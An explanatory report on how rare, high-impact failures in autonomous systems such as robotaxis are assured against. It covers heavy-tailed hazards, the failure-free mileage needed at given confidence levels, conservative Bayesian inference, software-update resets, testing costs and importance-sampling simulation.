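# Assuring rare, high-impact failures in autonomous systems, and estimating what the assurance costs

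## What rare, high-impact failures are and what it means to assure a system against them

Autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones and share-trading software, carry out tasks in the open world without a person directing each step. Such a system can perform well on average and still, very rarely, fail in a way that causes severe harm. These rare failures make it hard to decide whether to approve a system, because a developer can test for years without encountering the failure that will later kill someone. Driverless cars have the longest public record of rare failures, and much of the vocabulary comes from work on them.

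### The system, its limits and its exposure

Autonomy has no single agreed definition. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, list three traits on which there is some consensus: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, people intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. The paper classes a robot arm in an assembly plant as automated, not autonomous. The arm may run all day with nobody near it, but the plant controls everything the arm can encounter, so engineers can predict what it will do. High-speed trading software qualifies as autonomous even though it has no body. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's defence science laboratory, points out that people value these systems because they can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance,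 but that the same ability makes their behaviour hard to predict.

Developers reduce the difficulty by restricting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times of day) in which they mean it to operate. California, for example, allows Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot to drive only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, and never in construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog, according to *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). With older machines, a human pilot or driver judged whether conditions were outside the limits. Philip Koopman and William Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a driverless vehicle has to detect this without help, for instance when heavy rain falls despite a sunny forecast.

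Exposure is the amount of operation, in miles, hours or tasks, over which failures can occur. Suppose a failure happens on average once in a million miles. Ten test cars that each cover 20,000 miles a year will have it about once in five years. A commercial fleet of 5,000 of the same cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, will have it about 250 times a year. For this reason, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) bases the amount of assurance a system needs on how many copies will run, how long they will run, and the likelihood and consequences of failure.

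### Two meanings of "tail"

A tail event is a failure that is very unlikely in any one mile, hour or task but severe when it happens. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to large lottery prizes, with a loss in place of a win. A sample of a million tickets in Powerball, a US lottery, will probably contain no prize of a million dollars or more, even though those are the prizes people play for. Standard tests can likewise spend most of their budget on uneventful scenarios and reveal very little about how likely failure is, as the assurance company DNV notes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

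The related term "edge case" means something slightly different. Koopman uses it for anything under-represented in a system's training data, even if it is common in the world. For example, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as raincoats, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

The word "tail" itself has two meanings. On a chart of how often things happen, the tail is the region of events that hardly ever occur. On a chart of how much harm each mishap does, it is the region of the largest losses. A failure can belong to either region or to both:

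- One of the robotaxis in Koopman and Widen's collection of incidents drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. That is a rare event with a modest loss.
- Power cuts are a foreseeable part of city life, and one stationary car does little harm. Yet when the power failed in downtown San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and snarled traffic across the city, as Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* The trigger was fairly ordinary and the combined loss was large, because one cause struck the whole fleet at once.
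- In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, a car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. Here the sequence was rare and the injury far worse than in most robotaxi mishaps.

Rarity and extreme loss make risk hard to estimate for different reasons. A rare event takes many miles to observe, but it will show up with enough of them, real or simulated. Extreme losses make the average hard to estimate because it can depend heavily on the size of the worst case. For example, if the smallest loss is 1 and the probability density of a loss *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.5</sup>, the average loss with no upper limit is infinite, even though every individual loss is finite. With an upper limit *L*, the average is √*L*, so a worst case a hundred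 times larger makes the average ten times larger. Real losses do have a limit, since a fleet has only so many cars, but an analyst who has seen only ordinary mishaps has no data on where that limit lies.

Tail risk is the part of a system's total expected harm that comes from tail events. If a car has a $5,000 scrape every 100,000 miles and a $10 million crash every 100 million miles, the scrapes cost 5 cents a mile and the crashes 10 cents. Two-thirds of the expected harm therefore comes from the crashes, even though they are a thousand times rarer than the scrapes.

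### The heavy tail

A single rare hazard may contribute almost nothing to total risk. A heavy tail is the pattern in which so many different rare hazards exist that together they carry a large share of it. (Statisticians also call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme losses dominate it, which is the other meaning of "tail" again.)

Suppose a car faces 100,000 different hazards and meets each one, on average, once in 10 billion miles. Engineers would not expect to see any particular hazard in a test programme, but the car would meet one of the 100,000 every 100,000 miles on average. Completely fixing one hazard would remove a hundred-thousandth of the risk and increase the average distance between encounters from 100,000 miles to about 100,001. A car with only ten hazards, each met once in a million miles on average, would also meet a hazard every 100,000 miles, but fixing one would remove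 a tenth of the risk.

The same reasoning shows how much testing can reduce the risk. Suppose there are *N* hazards, each occurring at a rate *λ* per mile, and engineers drive *T* miles and perfectly repair every hazard they encounter. The chance that a given hazard stays hidden is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>, so the expected rate of events afterwards is *Nλe*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. Testing has little effect until *T* approaches 1/*λ*. For the car with 100,000 hazards, halving the risk takes about 7 billion test miles.

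Koopman set out the contrast with different figures in a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Koopman supposed a billion miles of testing, equal to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. Applying the formula to both, and to the 100,000-hazard example, gives these results:

| Number of hazards | Car meets each one once in | Miles per event before testing | Hazards met in 1 billion test miles | Miles per event after perfect repairs |
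|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | 1 million | practically all | about 22 billion |
| 100,000 | 10 billion miles | 100,000 | 9.5% | about 110,500 |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 1 million | 1% | about 1.01 million |

Koopman's two cars, in the first and last rows, are equally dangerous at the start. Testing removes nearly all of the danger from one and almost none from the other. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make vehicles acceptably safe. Vehicles would also need to detect when they have encountered something unexpected and stay safe while uncertain.

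Roads contain so many hazards mostly because ordinary things combine. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene allow more than a million combinations. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which any decent training set includes. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the whole long-tail problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and a driving environment that varies in very many ways at once.

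It is less certain how closely real roads resemble the last two rows. Koopman's slide on the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) says only "potentially even heavy-tailed". The equal rates are a simplification, since real hazards differ in frequency and testing catches the common ones early. The formula also simplifies repairs. Training a car to recognise people in yellow might deal with both raincoats and work vests, which would make progress faster than the table suggests. A repair can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

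If the tail is heavy, though, the usual practice of judging hazards one at a time can miss a large total risk. According to Koopman and Widen, car makers who follow ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, tend to work this way and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Each of the 100,000 hazards above might pass that test even if their combined risk is unreasonable. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks up.

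### Residual risk and assurance

Residual risk is what remains after all the chosen safety measures are in place. A car maker might add a second type of sensor to help detect pedestrians behind parked vans, but some pedestrians will still step out too late for either sensor to detect them. ISO 21448, a companion standard that covers hazards arising without any malfunction, requires developers to determine how much rare cases contribute to residual risk. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* explains that this is difficult because the data may contain few or none of these cases, and nobody can anticipate them all. In Koopman's view, developers need to catch only enough of them that people will accept the risk from the rest.

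Assurance is the work of producing and checking grounds for confidence that a system is safe enough. A drone maker does it when its engineers fly the craft in strong gusts, log every loss of control, and give the logs to colleagues who had no part in the design. Dstl distinguishes assurance from a guarantee of safety and from insurance, which pays out after an accident. The laboratory wants evidence against the system as well as for it, and suspects that testers who find no evidence against it have not looked hard enough. Too little assurance can lead people to use a system while it is still unsafe, or to hold back one that would have helped them.

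Developers usually gather the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car that must not drive in heavy rain, the case might include the claim that the car will stop safely when a storm begins, supported by sensor tests and track trials.

Independent assessment is a review of the safety case and its evidence by people outside the developer's team. In 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that would have required an independent assessment for entry, but it later withdrew the proposal. The assessors would have examined, among many other things, whether the developer's software tools for predicting driving performance were representative and accurate. A favourable report would have informed the agency's decision without settling it. The agency acknowledged that no existing test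 could conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe.

### Three kinds of cost

Discussions of assurance costs often confuse three different sums. One is what the developer pays for test miles, simulators and engineers' time to produce evidence. Even small items add up, such as having several people label the same training images to compare their answers, which Dstl mentions and which means paying for the same work several times.

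Checking the evidence is a separate expense from producing it. It consists largely of specialists' time, and it grows with the size and complexity of the operation under review. The developer may pay for both, which is one reason people confuse them. NHTSA estimated that applying to AV STEP would cost $506,732 on average and that taking part would cost $212,138 a year. The application figure includes the outside assessment but omits most of the cost of producing evidence, because the agency expected companies to have most of the required information already or to be planning to produce it anyway. The figure is therefore not the full cost of showing that a driverless car is safe.

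The third cost is that of the failure itself, much of which falls on people who never chose to use the system. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, according to Koopman and Widen. None definitively led to an injury through delay, but they took up crews' attention during emergencies. Unlike the other two costs, this one rises directly with exposure, and it is easy to overlook because it occurs so unevenly. If a crash costs $10 million and happens once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a year should expect to lose an average of $1 million a year, but in about nine years out of ten it will lose nothing.

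### Four views of how to assure against tail events

In practice, regulators combine methods. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which requires credible test environments and monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as the core of the regulation. People still disagree about which kind of evidence should count most, and there are four broad views.

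- **Measure:** developers should run the system in real conditions, count its failures and compare the rate with a benchmark such as human driving, an approach that a study quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* calls logical before asking whether it is practical.
- **Simulate:** testers should provoke dangerous conditions in simulation and estimate from the results how often failures would occur in normal operation, as *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes for driverless cars.
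- **Argue and review:** developers should set out in full why the system is acceptably safe, and outside experts should look for the holes in that argument before the public meets the system.
- **Release in stages:** operators should start with little exposure, watch closely, fix what they find and expand only as the evidence improves, because nobody can discover every hazard in advance.

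## Measuring the failure rate by operating the system

Counting failures over real street driving measures the risk that passengers and pedestrians actually bear. That risk depends on the whole vehicle, including its sensors, software and maintenance, and on the behaviour of everyone around it. The count includes any failures caused by faults that nobody has thought of, and it requires no theory about where those faults lie.

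Other ways of estimating the failure rate do need a theory of how the system fails. Suppose a car has a separate safety monitor that can stop it when the main driving software makes a mistake. Calculating how much safer the monitor makes the car requires knowing in which situations the main software fails, in which the monitor fails, how far the two sets overlap, and how often situations in the overlap occur in traffic. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini, who studies software reliability at City, University of London, considers this kind of analysis very useful for improving a design but less trustworthy for predicting accidents in a complex system, because it requires accurate knowledge of too many things. Strigini calls operating the car and counting its failures the "proof of the pudding".

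Strigini argues that goals such as improving road safety are quantitative, so somebody has to check whether investing in good design has achieved them. This is a reply to some engineers who would rather make that investment and skip the numbers. The more serious objection to counting failures is that severe ones are too rare to count without an enormous amount of driving.

### How long a failure-free test must be

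Suppose a system has the same small probability *r* of a severe failure in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true rate is no worse than *r* needs a test that a system at that rate would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *r*). For very small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so the test length is

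*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3, so the test must be long enough that a system exactly at the benchmark would fail about three times on average.

In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>). The distance rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level that car makers sometimes use for components.

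Here, 95% confidence means that a car worse than the benchmark would get through the test without a death at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

A car can also fail this test despite being safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

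Aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The same formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flight hours. To demonstrate the target by flying, a manufacturer would need the entire working lives of about 30 such fleets without a catastrophic failure.

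### Three questions about driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report by the US research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of this arithmetic to cars. At the time, Google's 55 autonomous cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too little driving to compare the cars' injury or death rates with those of human drivers, so Kalra and Paddock calculated how much would be enough. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. The table shows how far this fleet would have to drive, and how long that would take, to establish each of three things with 95% confidence.

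| What is counted (human rate per 100 million miles) | The rate is no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | The size of the rate, to within 20% | The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 11 billion miles, 500 years |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles, 2 months | 125 million miles, 5.7 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |
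| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles, 1 month | 51 million miles, 2.3 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

The distances in the last two columns are longer because real cars do fail, and estimating a failure rate requires many failures. Estimating it to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 96, failures, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for 96 deaths to occur.

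Comparing the cars with human drivers takes a distance of *λ*[(1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *λ*)]<sup>2</sup>, where *h* is the human rate, *λ* is the car's rate, 1.645 sets the 95% confidence and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. Because the distance is divided by the square of the gap between the rates, small improvements take extremely long distances to prove. If the cars were only 5% better than people, the test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the imagined fleet. Even if they were 20% better, about 99 people would die during the test, compared with about 124 if humans had driven the same distance.

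Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release. Their mathematics still holds, but fleets have grown. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the US industry's cumulative total rose from 44 million autonomous miles in mid-2023 to 145 million in May 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo alone passed 200 million in February 2026. A large operator can now realistically drive 275 million miles, but 11 billion is still far off. Most of the new miles also come from carrying the public, so developers get the measurement only after the release decision it was supposed to inform.

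The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Using a benchmark of 1.4 instead of 1.1 shortens the failure-free test from 272 million miles to 214 million.

### The limits that software engineers had already found

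Aviation researchers at NASA had run into the same problem a generation earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. They calculated that with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait about 114 years for the first failure. Tests of systems this expensive rarely involve more than ten copies, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

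Developers fix a system when it fails, and perhaps they can project the resulting improvement forward. Statistical tools for this, called reliability growth models, existed well before 1993. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over the course of six bugs. They assumed this steep improvement would continue indefinitely. The program would still need 23 bugs removed to meet the flight target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

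Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults get fixed first, so each later repair removes less risk. The heavy tail also appears in software unrelated to driving. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

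They also calculated how likely a system with no failures so far is to keep running without one. An observer who begins with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure should put the chance of a further *t* failure-free hours at *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with strong beliefs about the system, and those beliefs need evidence of their own.

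The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, in response to readers who took the 1993 paper to have set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Counting works well for modest targets. For a rate of one in 10,000, the formula gives about 30,000 failure-free demands, and that rate was the best that UK nuclear guidance allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

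### Adding prior confidence: conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car reaches public roads, its developers have usually simulated it, checked parts of its design and perhaps built similar vehicles. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine what they learned with test results. The analyst first spreads probability over the possible failure rates (the "prior" distribution), then shifts it towards the rates that best explain the results.

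When a test produces few failures or none, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one. Strigini complains that engineers who follow the usual advice, to pick a convenient mathematical function, have to pretend to know more than they do.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced, requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to systems that sometimes fail and applied it to driverless cars. For a record without deaths, it works as follows:

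1. The assessor sets the bound *p* that the car has to meet. Here it is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. The assessor names a stricter engineering goal *ε*, here a hundred times better than human drivers, and states a prior confidence *θ* that the car already meets it. The assessor also sets a floor of one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, because tyres and engines can fail on even a perfectly driven car.
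3. Many priors fit these statements. The assessor uses the one that leads to the least confidence at the end, which turns out to have only two points. It places probability *θ* exactly at the goal, because an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. It places the rest just above the bound, because a barely unacceptable car is the hardest kind of bad car to catch.
4. After *n* miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the car meets the bound: *θe*<sup>−*εn*</sup> / [*θe*<sup>−*εn*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)*e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>].
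5. Setting this equal to the required confidence *C* gives the test length: *n* = ln[*C*(1 − *θ*)/((1 − *C*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

With 90% prior confidence, reaching 95% takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. With only 10% prior confidence it takes 476 million, considerably more than the classical figure. The two methods require the same distance when the prior confidence is just under 50%. (Their results do not mean quite the same thing, since the Bayesian 95% really is a probability that the car meets the bound.)

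Most of the reduction in miles comes from the prior. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no miles. In the example, the assessor is 90% sure before the test that the car is already a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a very strong assumption when the test is intended to show that the car is as safe as they are. If the assessor were 90% sure only that the car was twice as safe, the formula would give 137 million miles.

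Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. Because these subsystems do not use machine learning, engineers can check them by conventional methods. The track record of similar systems could also help set the figure. But the researchers acknowledge that more work is needed on how to support strong enough beliefs, and Strigini described the necessary claims as "not commonly believable as of now". The method is probably most useful for showing how much of a safety claim rests on driving and how much on what people believed beforehand.

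It is also very sensitive to failure. If one person dies during the test, the least favourable prior now places the 90% probability at the floor. A nearly perfect car would almost never have killed anyone, so the death counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, the total distance required in the same example rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to 435 million.

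Much of the increase comes from how little the assessor has assumed about the failure rate in advance. An assessor who could justify placing the 90% exactly at the engineering goal would need about 496 million miles after one death. Zhao and colleagues defend the caution as being in the interest of public safety. They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior from one question to answer another. For instance, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound does not give the highest estimate of the average failure rate, so using it for that estimate produces an optimistic result.

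### What the count takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the probability of failure is the same for every mile and independent of what happened on other miles. Real driving departs from this assumption in several ways.

Even if the failure rate varies from street to street, the average measured in testing still applies to future driving that has the same mix of streets, weather and traffic. It may not apply if the mix changes, and it doesn't give the rate for any one part of the mix. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and 5% of those miles are at night in the rain. That is less than 14 million miles in those conditions, which at 95% confidence rules out only rates above about 22 deaths per 100 million miles, twenty times the human average. An operator that moved into a rainier city could not rely on the original figure. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this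 by estimating failure probabilities situation by situation, without assuming one constant rate, although each estimate then has less data behind it.

The outcomes of different miles may also depend on each other. A sudden change in conditions can cause a run of mistakes. For example, the San Francisco power cut stalled hundreds of robotaxis at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a term for the chance that one failure follows another, and allows the assessor to doubt that the miles are independent. If the assessor has even a little doubt, failure-free miles raise confidence at first but eventually start to lower it.

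A very long record without failures has two possible explanations. The car may be excellent, or its outcomes may be so strongly correlated that one success practically guarantees the next, perhaps because the routes are easy or the monitoring misses failures. More failure-free miles cannot show which explanation is right. Salako and Zhao give a formula for a simple reactor protection system that might contain no faults. If an assessor is 70% sure that the system is faultless and has a 10% suspicion that test results are positively correlated, confidence can never rise above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however long the test. For a car, which nobody expects to be faultless, confidence eventually falls as the failure-free record grows. A record with a few isolated failures can support more confidence than a perfect one, because a failure followed by a success shows that one outcome does not determine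 the next.

Deaths are unambiguous but rare. Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over, are more common, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using them to judge safety. Nervous drivers take over when they do not need to, and inattentive ones miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. Drivers may also become less attentive as the software improves. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could reduce them without making the car any safer.

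If a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so even a precise log can be hard to interpret. Somebody has to work out what would have happened without the braking. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record that such a monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a real danger. They found that these logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Their own analysis assumes that someone has labelled each event correctly.

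### When an update resets the count

The assumption that causes the most trouble in practice is that the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. This strictness is justified because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount. A trend of past improvement gives no warning of such an increase, so the first sign could be a crash.

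*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimates that Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 involve three software versions over roughly 116 million miles in four cities. That averages about 39 million miles per version, one-seventh of the 275 million needed. Even if a version had no deaths in 39 million miles, that would rule out only rates above 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. At the same pace, Waymo would have to freeze its software for more than two years to complete one test, leaving known faults unfixed during that time.

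Throwing away all earlier experience after every update seems excessive, and Strigini calls the idea crazy. The harder question is how much of it to keep. Zhao and colleagues take a version with 69 million miles and no deaths, enough for 95% confidence in the earlier example, and ask how far its replacement has to drive to earn the same confidence:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
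|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update therefore adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the strong prior belief applied to the old version and only a weaker belief connects the two. Under these assumptions, too much good experience with the old version can even count against the new one, because the remaining suspicion that the new version is worse matters more if the old one turns out to be almost perfect.

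Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that a stronger kind of argument removes this oddity. The argument is that the update is probably no less safe than the old version, however safe the old version was. For example, if the update adds an independent monitor whose only action is to stop the car when it is in danger, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. If confidence in such an argument is *φ*, then with unlimited good experience of the old version, confidence in the new one on the day of release is also *φ*. If *φ* is 90%, the update then needs the same 69 million miles as in the earlier example to reach 95% confidence.

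This helps when safety equipment is added to a car. It is harder to apply to a retrained neural network, which may handle some situations better and others worse. As a partial solution, Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple, unchanging safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the learning software changes. They call this only a first approximation, since new driving software also changes the mistakes that the subsystem has to catch.

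### What the miles would cost

The total cost depends on the cost of a test mile. This estimate assumes $2 a mile, made up of $1.60 for a safety driver paid $40 an hour and travelling at 25 miles per hour, and $0.40 for the vehicle. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and the totals would change in proportion.

| Test against the human death rate | Miles | Cost at $2 a mile |
|---|---|---|
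| Classical, no deaths | 275 million | $550 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence, no deaths | 69 million | $138 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence, no deaths | 476 million | $952 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence, one death | 1.56 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Measuring the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Showing a 20% improvement | 11.3 billion | $22.7 billion |

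Testing updates adds to these costs. Repeating the classical test for three versions would cost $1.65 billion. Under Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, confirming an update would cost $38 million if engineers are 99% sure it is no worse than the previous version, and $340 million if they are 80% sure. On these figures, a developer could justify spending a good deal on analysis that raises confidence from 80% to 99%, provided the extra confidence is warranted.

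A commercial robotaxi service can avoid most of the cost of testing, because passengers pay for the miles and there is no safety driver. But the test then puts the public at risk. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, the operator should expect about three deaths in the 275 million miles.

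## Provoking rare failures in simulation

Ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, so testers who can choose the conditions should run most of their tests in dangerous ones. DNV gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds little can go wrong, but when the gap is short and the speed high, an abrupt stop by the car in front causes a collision. In a simulator, testers can repeat that stop as often as they like without hurting anyone and put every new software version through the same trials.

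If simulated traffic is realistic, crashes will be as rare in simulation as on the road, so simulation alone doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a probability *p* to within a relative error *ε* takes about 1/(*pε*<sup>2</sup>) random runs. For a one-in-a-million crash and a 10% error, that is 100 million runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, consider testing by mileage impractical even in simulation. Simulation reduces the testing needed when dangerous situations are made more common than in real traffic and the estimate is then corrected for that change.

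### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the usual way to make that correction. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a particular run *x* in ordinary traffic, and *Q*(*x*) the probability with which the testers generate it. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the crash probability from *N* runs is

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) × *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*Q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

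The ratio *P*/*Q* is the weight of the run. If testers make a situation 5,000 times more common than it is in traffic, each simulated crash in that situation counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as the testers have some chance of generating every kind of run that can end in a crash.

Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one run out of 10,000, and the car under test hits it in 1% of those cases and never crashes otherwise. The true crash probability is then one in a million per run. A tester can do 100,000 runs, either drawing them at random or arranging for an emergency stop in half of them.

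| | Plain random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an emergency stop | 10 | 50,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.1 | 500 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Variance contributed by each run | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Standard error, relative to the true value | 316% | 4.5% |

The variance is about 5,000 times smaller, so plain testing would need roughly 500 million runs to be as precise.

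Real systems can fail in many ways, which makes the choice of *Q* harder. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

(1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*<sup>2</sup>/*r*]

Here *r* is the share of steered runs that end in failure, and *χ*<sup>2</sup> measures how unevenly the steering has increased the frequency of different routes to failure. In the braking example, *r* is 0.5%, and *χ*<sup>2</sup> is zero because every crash has the same weight. Testers want steering to make failures frequent and to increase the frequency of every route to failure by about the same factor.

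If the testers overlook a route to failure, their estimate can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the same car also fails to detect some pedestrians, and this causes one further crash per million ordinary runs, so the true rate is two in a million. The method is still right on average, but hardly any individual estimate is close, because the expected number of pedestrian crashes in the 50,000 runs without an emergency stop is only 0.05. About 95% of the time, the testers see none and report one in a million, with an apparent error of 4.5%. The rest of the time, a single pedestrian crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in a million, roughly ten times the true rate.

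DNV recommends drawing some test runs from ordinary conditions to protect against wrong guesses about where the danger lies. If half the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, whereas without them a crash of a kind the guess overlooked might have a weight in the thousands. This limits how much a single crash can distort the estimate, but the tests can still miss crashes. The braking example already has this protection.

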